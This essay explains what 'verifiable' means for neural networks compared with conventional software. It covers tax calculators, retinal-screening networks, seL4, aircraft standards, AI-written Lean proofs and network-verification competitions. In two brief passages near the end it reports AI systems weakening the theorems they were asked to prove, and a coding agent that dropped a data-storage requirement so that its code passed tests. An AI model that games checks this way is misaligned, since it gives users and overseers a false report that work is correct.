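# Whether neural networks should be verified more strictly than other software, and what "verifiable" means for them

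## The dispute and three meanings of "verifiable"

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples, whereas conventional software follows instructions written by people or tools. Critics object to using neural networks where errors matter. Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University, argues that nobody can adequately verify them and that serious applications should therefore avoid them. The usual reply is that hardly anyone proves ordinary software correct either. Kleppmann (2025) says in *Prediction* that such proofs are uncommon even among engineers who build medical devices and aircraft.

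Both statements can be true, because "verify" has several meanings. It can refer to a mathematical proof, a good score on a test before approval, or a result that stays the same when somebody runs the system again.

### How a network computes and how training sets its weights

A neural network is made of artificial neurons, each of which is a small formula. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. If the inputs are 2 and 3, the weights are 0.5 and −0.2, and the constant is 0.1, the sum is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5. A common function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so this neuron outputs 0.5. A network arranges many neurons in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. In a network that checks photographs of eyes for disease, the first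 inputs are the brightness values of the pixels and the last layer produces a score. The software reports disease if the score is above a cut-off. Anyone who had the weights could do this arithmetic by hand, given enough time.

Training sets the weights. The developer starts with roughly random values, feeds in an example with a known right answer, and measures how far the output is from that answer. Suppose the neuron above should have produced 1. Raising the first weight by 0.1 would raise the output by 0.2, and raising the second by 0.1 would raise it by 0.3, so both should go up, the second by more. The training software calculates a correction like this for every weight, makes small changes, and repeats the process with more examples, often millions of times. In image networks, the early layers typically come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and the later layers to more complex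 patterns such as faces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, stresses that these features come from training, not hand-written code.

People design a network's layers, measure of error and training procedure, but nobody writes the rule that leads from pixels to diagnosis, and usually nobody could. An eye doctor recognises a small haemorrhage on the retina but cannot say what pixel values all such haemorrhages have in common. Developers use training for exactly these tasks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the common view of networks as programs that emerge from data, with no person guiding the steps of the computation. The rule is also hard to read from the finished weights. The AI company Anthropic admits in *Tracing the thoughts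 of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how its models do most of the things they do.

### Specification, verification and validation

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. Verification checks whether the system meets that statement. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the entry *verification* includes a definition from the quality standard ISO 9000, which calls for objective evidence that a system fulfils its specified requirements. Validation checks whether the system does what its users need, which includes checking that the specification was the right one. A system that perfectly implements a mistaken specification therefore passes verification but fails validation. NIST's entry *validation* refers to the requirements of a specific intended use and, in another definition, to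 the true needs of stakeholders. Baylor University's *The Difference Between Verification and Validation in Software Testing* quotes the computer scientist Barry Boehm's two questions: "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation.

Formal verification is much stricter than verification under the ISO definition. It requires a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification for every input the specification covers, while the ISO definition requires only "objective evidence", which can include test results. Standards differ in how they use the term. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, part of an online systems engineering handbook, lists several evidence-based definitions, but a manual from the software vendor Squoring reproduces one from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 that defines verification as "formal proof of program correctness".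 An engineer who claims to have verified a program and a critic who denies that anyone could verify a network may therefore both be able to cite a standard.

### A tax calculator and an eye-scan network

A tax calculator computes what a household owes from rules that were written down before anyone programmed them. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) uses Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code as its running example. The section lets people who sell their main home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their taxable income, or up to $500,000 for couples who file jointly and meet certain conditions. A programmer can write this in a few lines of code, and a reader can compare those lines with the paragraphs they came from.

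An eye-scan network examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can end in blindness. Its developers convey the task through labelled examples. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* recounts a 2016 study in which Gulshan and colleagues at Google trained a network on over 128,000 retinal images that ophthalmologists had graded. The grades record which images count as diseased. Written severity scales exist, but they describe what a trained person sees, and no document translates them into conditions on pixels.

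### Proved against a specification

To prove a tax calculator correct, one must show that it gives the result the law prescribes for every possible combination of inputs. Anyone with the source code and the necessary skill could attempt this, as long as a formal version of the law exists to compare the code with. The French tax authority has to turn about 3,500 pages of tax code into a program, and *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes researchers working with the authority towards such a proof.

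In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had AI models translate US tax forms and the official instructions into code. They picked 50 cells (the boxes on a form) at random and compared one model's code for each cell with a reference implementation. An AI tool proved the two versions equivalent for 43 cells. For the other seven, it found a counterexample, an input on which the versions differ. The model's code was wrong in six of these cases. In the seventh, the reference wrongly gave qualifying widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000, where the instructions specify $200,000.

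The weak spot here is the formal version of the law. Merigoux and colleagues point out that legal prose contains ambiguities and leaves some cases uncovered, so whoever formalises it has to make choices, preferably with a lawyer's help. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues, 2022) counts the lack of explicit specifications among the main barriers to debugging US tax software. Statutes, regulations and rulings together run to nearly 9,000 pages. The tax calculator is a less tidy example than it looks, though people who disagree about its specification can at least consult the text of the law.

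For the eye-scan network, a comparable proof would have to show that it flags the photographs of diseased eyes and no others. Nobody knows how to write that statement in mathematical form. Narrower statements are possible, and the best known is robustness. Cordeiro and colleagues define a network f as robust around an input x̂ if, for every input x,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ,

where ‖·‖ measures distance and ε and δ are small constants. Applied to an eye scan, this means that no alteration of the photograph within the limit ε, however cunning, moves the score by more than δ. A proof of this kind normally starts from the weights, so the maker could supply it, or an outsider to whom the maker hands the network.

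### Tested for accuracy before approval

Accuracy testing is less demanding and works in much the same way for both systems. Testers run each system on a sample of cases with known answers and count the errors. If a system must pass before anyone may sell or use it, this is called pre-approval testing.

Accountants can work out the answers a tax calculator should give. Han and colleagues used 51 returns written by certified public accountants. On the code for tax year 2024, those returns exercised about 73% of the branches, the alternative paths that a program takes depending on the taxpayer's circumstances, so a program could get every return right and still have untested branches. Anyone with a copy of the program and money for an accountant could run such a test, but Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues judged expert answers impractically expensive for their purpose. They instead compared the program's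 results for pairs of similar, fictitious taxpayers. This showed that the 2020 version of a popular open-source program failed to exclude married people filing separately from a credit for which they were not eligible that year.

Two rates matter for the eye-scan network: sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports a study of the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised, in 2018. The study enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics, and its goals, fixed in advance, were sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 82.5%. A test like this takes patients, cameras and trained graders. A hospital could run one on its own patients, but before approval the testing falls mainly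 to the maker, with outside graders as a safeguard. Most of Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) work for the maker of the network they tested in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, but an independent centre supplied the right answers. Three readers there, who could not see the network's output, graded each patient's images and settled disagreements by majority vote.

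The known answer for an eye scan is therefore an expert judgement, and experts differ. *Variability in Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Retinal Photography* reports that when specialists, trainees, family doctors and medical students graded the same 200 photographs, their agreement ranged from fair to very good. Some of that spread surely reflects the mix of expertise, but disagreement between graders is also why trials rely on panels.

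### Reproducible on demand

Anyone who demands reproducibility has to specify which result should come out the same. For a tax calculator, the simplest test is to enter the same return twice and compare the amounts, which any taxpayer with the same version of the program can do. Recomputing the tax independently can be much harder. When researchers reverse-engineered the French income tax system, they found 80,000 lines in an in-house language and 6,000 lines of hand-written C. According to Merigoux and colleagues, only the handful of experts who maintain that language could audit the system.

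For the eye-scan network, "verifiable" could mean at least three things. A clinic can test whether the network is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives exactly the same output, by feeding in the same image file twice and comparing the results. Someone with the original images and grades can repeat the training run to see whether it yields the same network, though the developer may be the only one who has that data. Another hospital can check whether the measured sensitivity holds up among its own patients.

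Dvey-Aharon and colleagues tested whether the software's result stayed the same when several novice operators photographed the same people repeatedly with more than one camera. They call agreement under identical conditions repeatability and agreement across operators and devices reproducibility. Their figures describe the whole procedure of camera, operator and software. Because every new photograph is a new input, a deterministic network could still do badly on both measures.

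### How the meanings come apart

An eye-scan network that answered "not detected" for every photograph would be perfectly reproducible. It would also be provably robust, with δ = 0 for any ε, because its output never changes. Yet it would miss every case of disease. In the first trial that Dvey-Aharon and colleagues describe, 12.3% of participants had the disease, so this network would have been right about nearly 88% of participants, which is a good reason to report sensitivity and specificity separately.

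Cordeiro and colleagues recall the finding that even the most accurate networks fail the robustness property. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can flip its classification. An ordinary test sample is unlikely to contain such images, so accuracy on that sample does not measure robustness.

Accuracy is also distinct from repeatability. The language models behind chatbots usually pick each word at random, with probabilities that the network computes. Suppose such a system read eye scans and had a 95% chance of the right verdict on every scan, with a fresh random draw each time. It would be 95% accurate on average, but two runs on the same scan would disagree 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). Reusing the same random draws would make the answers repeatable without making them more accurate.

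These meanings overlap in some cases. If a specification gives the one right answer for every input, a proof that a program meets it also establishes the program's accuracy and repeatability, to the extent that the specification is right. A complete formal version of the tax law would be such a specification. But code proved equivalent to the faulty reference program of Han and colleagues would have granted widowed taxpayers $200,000 too much every time, even though the proof was valid. Only validation, in this case comparing the reference program with the official instructions, would have revealed the error. Nobody has such a specification for the eye-scan network, so even if the network is proved robust, its accuracy must still be measured on patients.

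## How conventional software is checked before use

A company that maintains a tax calculator changes the code many times a year. Each change normally goes through several checks before release, but none of them proves that the calculator computes the right tax.

### Types, reviews, tests and patches

Many programming languages sort values into types, such as numbers, dates and text. A type checker rejects code that confuses them, for example by adding a filing date to an income. In a strict language, passing this check proves that every operation will receive the right type of value in every run of the program, but not that the value itself is correct. Code that applies last year's tax rate still passes, because that rate is also a number.

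In code review, a colleague reads the change and questions anything that looks wrong. Unit tests run one small part of the program on inputs with known answers. Regression testing reruns existing tests, including those that once exposed a bug, after every change, because changes often bring old bugs back. Many companies then release the new version to a small share of users and extend it to everyone only if few crashes or complaints follow. If users find bugs after that, the company issues patches.

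Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, cites a report that regression tests execute less than 30% of a program's code. Testing all of it keeps revealing errors up to the last line tested, but it is expensive, and for critical software in space it reportedly raised costs about fourfold. Hoare also roughly estimates that professional programs could contain between one and ten errors per thousand lines on delivery.

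Proof is rare by comparison, though the evidence for this is informed judgement rather than a count. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cites proved cryptography, operating-system kernels and compilers that are in use. Yao writes that formal verification remains rare in production because each of these took experts so much work. Kleppmann estimates, in what he calls a wild guess, that a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs.

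### Aircraft software under DO-178C

Makers of aircraft software face much stricter demands, and they too meet them mostly without mathematical proof. They follow DO-178C, a standard that the US organisation RTCA published in 2011. Engineers assign the software a level based on what would happen if it failed, from A if a failure could bring down the aircraft to E if it would not affect safety. At higher levels the developer must produce more evidence, and people other than the programmer must carry out more of the checks.

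Much of this evidence concerns traceability. The developer links every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, so an auditor can follow the links in either direction. The developer must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement. Individual weights in a neural network do not correspond to individual requirements, so European aviation regulators have been developing a separate approach called learning assurance.

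Developers must also measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code their tests have exercised. Suppose a line of code permits reverse thrust if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. At level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At level B, they must also make each decision come out both ways, so that the code permits reverse thrust in one test and blocks it in another. Level A requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough here: one with both conditions true, one with only the wheels on the ground, and one with only the lever pulled. For a decision with n conditions, n + 1 tests can be enough, while trying every combination would take 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is 11 tests against 1,024, so even level A falls far short of checking all possible inputs.

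Urban and Miné (2021) report in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that reviews and large test campaigns account for more than half the cost of developing aircraft software. DO-333, a supplement to the aircraft software standard, lets developers replace some of this work with formal methods, as long as the methods are sound, meaning that whatever a tool reports as proved is true. Urban and Miné describe how several tools work together in practice. Frama-C proves that individual functions meet their specifications, and it completes 95% of the necessary steps automatically. Its proofs assume that the program never makes errors such as reading from an invalid memory address. A second tool, Astrée, checks for such errors across whole programs of up to a few million lines. Both tools examine source code, and the standard accepts their results for the finished machine code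 only if the translation between the two is also certified. Developers can meet this requirement with CompCert, a compiler that comes with a proof that its translation is correct.

### Why software without proof mostly works

Hoare helped found the mathematical study of program correctness in the late 1960s, when many of his colleagues expected software that had not been proved correct to cause disasters. By 1996 he had concluded that they had been too pessimistic. He cited Mackenzie's analysis of several thousand deaths that investigators had reliably attributed to dependence on computers. Software errors caused only about ten of these deaths, mostly through miscalculated radiation doses in cancer treatment.

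Hoare's explanation is that software engineers had adopted the habits of other engineers. At each stage of a project, designers have to convince experienced colleagues that their work is sound, and they redo it if they can't. When a test fails, good managers look for the cause in how the team works, so tests improve later code as well as the code under test. Programmers also over-engineer, for instance by making a program check its own data while it runs. Proof played only a small direct part, but he thinks its concepts helped reviewers reason about code.

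He was more puzzled by the success of debugging, where programmers fix each bug as they find it. He compares it to fighting mosquitoes by swatting only the ones that bite, which ought to be hopeless. He suggests it would work if there were two populations, one that bites immediately and a larger one that hardly ever bites, because people can live with the second once the first is gone.

This is plausible for a telephone exchange, whose callers use it in much the same way every year. It is much less reassuring when somebody searches for rarely triggered bugs to exploit, as the PHP flaws of October 2026 showed. PHP is a programming language that runs on roughly 70% of websites, and its users had been finding bugs in it for about three decades. According to Tredger's *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (2026), two flaws in PHP let attackers run their own code on a server without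 logging in. Researchers had suspected a weakness in 2024 but could not find a way to exploit it until they had help from AI models.

Details of the flaws reportedly leaked before the planned announcement. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies saw attempted attacks before the PHP developers released their fixes on 21 October. Some websites went offline as a precaution, and Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes a PHP core developer's warning that only upgrading would help. Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, recounts that administrators worldwide had to patch at once. Website owners had to do emergency work and lost service, and attackers could have taken over a large part of the web.

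### What a proof cost in 2009

Software can also be proved correct, and the best-documented example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that seL4's code does what its specification requires. They used Isabelle, a proof assistant, in which people construct a proof and software checks every step.

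They worked with three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification defines the effect of each operation, an executable specification adds data structures and algorithms, and the C code is what programmers wrote for actual use. The team showed that each version can only do things that the more abstract one permits:

behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(executable specification) ⊆ behaviours(abstract specification).

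If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and no program can subvert it with malformed requests.

The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and its proof has about 200,000 lines. Designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which about nine went into tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. Klein and colleagues expected that a second kernel of this kind would need six person-years of proof and eight in total, twice their estimate for conventional development without assurance.

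Proving software correct can cost less than certifying it to a strict standard. High-level security certification of seL4 would have cost $87 million by an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code. NICTA (2009), the Australian research centre behind the project, put the cost of the verification at $6 million.

A change to the code can invalidate part of the proof. When the team added a simple operation that bundles existing ones, they spent a day on the code and less than a week on the proof. A change to the way programs reply to each other's messages affected less than 5% of the code, but it involved assumptions throughout the kernel, and updating the proof took about a person-year. Companies that update their products every week would find this hard to sustain.

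Kleppmann argues that proof is rare because, for most systems, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of the proof that would remove them. He adds that users bear much of the cost of bugs, so developers have less reason to pay for prevention.

The proof of the seL4 kernel uncovered 144 bugs in its C code. Student projects and work on a version for other processors had already found 16 before verification began in earnest. Many of the bugs were typos, some serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

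### Where the bugs in verified software lay

A proof covers only part of what happens when a program runs. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of low-level code were correct. Trustworthy Systems, the group responsible for seL4, counted 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C as verified at the time; the remaining 1,200 start up the machine.

Assuming that compilers were correct was risky, because a compiler translates source code into machine instructions and a faulty one can spoil a correct program. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years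 they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. One version of GCC, a popular compiler, mistranslated a comparison so that the program treated 1 as greater than 255.

Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved that its central stages preserve the meaning of a program. Using Csmith, they found six bugs that made CompCert generate wrong code. These were in the front end, which processes the source code first and which the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which lacked a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The next tool in the chain happened to catch those. They found no bugs in the proved central stages, although all the other compilers had bugs in theirs. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, they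 could no longer make the version then under development generate wrong code.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found the same pattern in a different kind of software. They examined three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers and must keep those copies consistent when machines or connections fail. They found 16 bugs:

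| Where the bugs lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Proved protocols | 0 |

One server, for example, crashed because its developers assumed that a client's request would always arrive in one piece. Two of the bugs in the tools were worse in principle, since they could make a verifier accept incorrect programs. Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that three research prototypes are a small sample, but they searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol errors. Protocols are hard to get right, and even mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs.

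The two studies are good evidence that proof works where people apply it. They also give users of a verified program a reason to keep testing the code that the proof doesn't cover. Fonseca and colleagues built a test kit for this, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

### How AI is lowering the cost

Proof assistants suit AI models well, because the software rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. In February 2026, de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, described an early result. De Moura created Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so he has a stake in the matter. His colleague Kim Morrison had the AI model Claude rewrite zlib, a compression library that countless programs use, in Lean. With little human guidance, Claude then proved that compressing data and decompressing it again returns the original:

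decompress(compress(d, l)) = ok(d) for every compression level l and all data d with size(d) < 1024³ bytes.

Here "ok" means that decompression succeeds. The size limit is one gibibyte, which de Moura attributes to how the AI constructed the proof, not to the format. The theorem is narrower than "zlib is correct", because by itself it would also hold for a pair of functions that left the data unchanged and saved no space.

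*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes using an AI agent to attack the new library. The agent ran the program over 105 million times on generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code but two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. The other was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. The pattern is much the same as in CompCert and the distributed systems.

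Larger proofs soon followed. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a proof about one stage of CertiRocq, a verified compiler for another family of languages. Its author had abandoned the proof because it would take too long. Claude wrote it, about 7,800 lines, in roughly four days. The author gave hints when Claude got stuck but wrote none of the proof code. A comparable proof had taken several months by hand. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated workflow that researches existing code, writes specifications for it and tries to prove them, with almost no human labour. Applied to three codebases, it produced more than 1,200 theorems and exposed real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

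By autumn the proofs had become much larger again. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs concern compiled code, so they do not depend on a correct compiler. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), they run to 180 million lines, which is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. No team of human experts could have written so much, although length is a poor measure of difficulty and security properties are a narrower target than everything a kernel should do. In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026) that AI agents at Google DeepMind had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app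 Signal down to machine instructions, in more than three million lines of Lean.

Kleppmann argues that a model's mistakes hardly matter here, because the proof checker is small and it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past it. This is mostly right, but Lean has had a soundness bug. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, recommends further tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code. The CertiRocq developer warns of a different problem, that models sometimes quietly weaken the statement they are supposed to prove. The checker then accepts a valid proof of the wrong theorem, and only somebody who reads the statement will notice.

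### The specification remains expensive

The hard part of specifying software is finding out whether the specification is right. Writing the seL4 specification took about four person-months, compared with 20 person-years for the proof. NICTA counted about 150 bugs in the specification, which people found only because they were trying to prove things about it. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say the proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the specification is a third as long as the code and uses simpler concepts, so people are more likely to spot errors in it.

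Often there is no written specification to check a program against. Yang and colleagues note that compiler writers had never written down precisely what many of their optimisations were supposed to guarantee. AI models have done best at verification when they are given a specification. Yao found that GPT-5.4 solved 95% of 423 verification tasks with a budget of 50 calls to the model, on a benchmark that supplied the specifications. Some requirements, such as never reading from an invalid memory address, are the same for nearly every program and can be reused, but the people who want a particular program have to say what it is for.

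An agent that works from an incomplete statement of what people want can go badly wrong. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The code passed every test, and a proof would not have caught the problem either unless the specification had required storage.

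Kleppmann and de Moura both expect engineers' work to shift towards writing specifications as proofs become easier to produce. Kleppmann thinks this is progress because writing a specification, though it still takes expertise, is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. As a shortcut, de Moura suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct, then having an AI write a fast one and prove that the two always give the same output. This would suit a compression library or a tax form, but not the eye-scan network, because nobody can write an obviously correct program for that task.

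## Proving properties of a neural network

Without a complete specification, researchers prove narrower properties of neural networks. They have made real progress, though mostly on small networks.

### What a verifier has to show

Nearly all of these properties have the same form. Cordeiro and colleagues describe verifying a network f as deciding whether

for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

The precondition P selects certain inputs, and the postcondition Q is what the outputs for those inputs must satisfy. A verifier is a program that either finds a counterexample, an input that meets P but whose output violates Q, or shows that none exists.

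In a robustness property, P confines x to a small region around a known input c. For networks that sort inputs into classes, Q usually requires the class to stay the same:

‖x − c‖ ≤ ε implies argmax f(x) = argmax f(c),

where argmax picks the class with the highest score. Researchers often measure distance by the largest change to any single brightness value. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, ε = 1/255 then lets every value in an ordinary digital image move one step up or down, all at the same time.

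Engineers can also write properties about the job a network does. The oldest example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the angles between the two, and scores five possible outputs: a strong or weak turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". The output with the lowest score becomes the advice. Under Property 3, which the designers of the collision-avoidance software wrote, the network must never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and moving closer. Here P sets a range for each of the five measurements, and Q requires at least one other score to be lower than the score for "clear of conflict".

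Researchers write these properties in a language called VNN-LIB. Its first version was clumsy. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. The first version also allowed only one network per property, so researchers could not directly ask whether two networks always agree. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) removed that limit and gave the language a precise grammar and meaning.

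### A proof by hand

A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to verify on paper:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the property to prove is f ≤ 1. When we run the network on a few inputs, the outputs satisfy the property, such as 1 for (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0.3, 0.8), but there are infinitely many inputs to try.

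Bound propagation sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers:

1. Both inputs are in [0, 1], so x₁ − x₂ is in [−1, 1].
2. ReLU turns this range into [0, 1].
3. The same steps give [0, 1] for the second neuron.
4. The sum of the two neurons is therefore in [0, 2].

This proves f ≤ 2, which is true but too weak. The calculation allows both neurons to output 1 at once, although at least one of them outputs 0 for every input.

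Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then x₂ − x₁ is at most zero, so the second neuron outputs 0 and f = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first neuron outputs 0 and f = x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1. Every input falls under one of these cases, so f ≤ 1 for every input.

Verifiers automate this procedure, which is called branch and bound. They compute bounds and stop if these prove the property. Otherwise they split the problem, either on the sign of a neuron or by cutting an input range in half, and try again on each part. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) judge such methods by soundness, which the aircraft software standard also requires, and by completeness, which means recognising every true property. Propagating ranges is sound but incomplete, because it can only answer "unknown" when asked whether f ≤ 1. Adding the split makes it complete for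 networks like this one.

Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing each neuron with its line gives

f ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1,

because the inputs cancel. Many of the best verifiers use linear bounds of this kind, which preserve some of the connection between neurons that plain ranges lose. In deeper networks the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up, so these tools often have to split as well.

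### Decidable, but hard

A fixed ReLU network performs the same steps for every input and then stops. Each of its n neurons is either on or off, so there are at most 2ⁿ combinations, and for each combination the network reduces to a linear formula. Standard methods can check a linear formula against linear conditions. A computer could therefore settle any property stated as linear conditions by checking every combination, so the problem is decidable.

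Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that software verification is undecidable in general. Programs can contain loops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. No such limit applies to ReLU networks, so in theory they are easier to verify than software, which contradicts the view that networks are unverifiable by nature. The advantage matters less in practice because the people who proved the seL4 kernel correct had to verify only one program and could write it to suit the proof.

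Checking every combination is also impractical for any network of useful size. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Better methods avoid most of this work in many cases but probably cannot in all of them, because the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that a fast method exists for all such problems.

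One of these problems is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Manino and colleagues built test networks that encode such formulas, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "x₁ or not x₂" fails only when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, which is the only case where ReLU(x₂ − x₁) outputs 1. Another part of the network computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x between 0 and 1. This is zero only if x is 0 or 1, so it rules out values in between. When these pieces cover the whole formula, finding a counterexample means solving the formula.

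Networks trained for practical tasks are often easier to verify than this worst case. A neuron that stays on or stays off for every input in the region needs no split. The difficulty therefore depends on how many neurons can switch, and that number tends to grow with the size of the network and the region. Manino and colleagues report that networks of more than a few million neurons remain a challenge.

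### What verifiers solved in 2026

The best evidence of what verifiers can do comes from an annual competition that started in 2020. The latest round had 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from seven the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

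The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems in 24 groups, called benchmarks. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, either "proved" or a valid counterexample. It got nothing for running out of time or answering "unknown", and it lost 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raised a tool's expected score only if the guess was more than 93.75% likely to be right. To give every benchmark equal weight, the organisers scaled the scores so that the best tool on each received 100.

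α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points. It solved 94% of the problems. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The overall figure conceals large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
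|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advice) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Vision transformers (tiny photographs) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

When researchers first studied the ACAS Xu networks, some proofs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They found counterexamples in 47 of the problems, which shows that the networks sometimes violate the properties being checked. Some of these failures may be less alarming than they seem, because the organisers applied the first four properties to all 45 networks, as later research had done.

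VGG16 has roughly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of the VGG16 problems. A network's size is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG16 properties allow changes to only one pixel, so the verifier has a much smaller set of inputs to check than if the whole image could change. Transformers also contain more complicated functions than ReLU, which are harder to bound.

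The 61.5% success rate also depends on the choice of problems. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer benchmark, left only hard cases by removing images that a basic method could already verify and images for which a search had found a counterexample. But the team had also made the networks easier to verify by giving them only two or three layers. These networks classify about 60% of the test images correctly, on a collection with just ten classes.

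A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this result deserves caution. The team that proposed the benchmark warns that it may not expose false proofs, because it no longer includes most problems with known counterexamples. The organisers also penalised ACT ten times on other benchmarks.

On traffic signs, every problem that α,β-CROWN solved ended in a counterexample. No tool proved a single network robust around a single sign.

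Kaulen provides a better estimate for typical images. He trained six image networks with a method that makes robustness easier to prove, then gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions, and it ran out of time on only 5%. But the training reduces accuracy, and more so for larger ε. On tiny photographs in ten classes, one network classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and for 66% the verifier also proved that no change of up to 2/255 would alter the class. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 scored 57.2% and 35.5%. Networks trained purely for accuracy classify well over 95% of such images correctly, so a buyer who insists on provable robustness has to accept many more errors on unaltered images.

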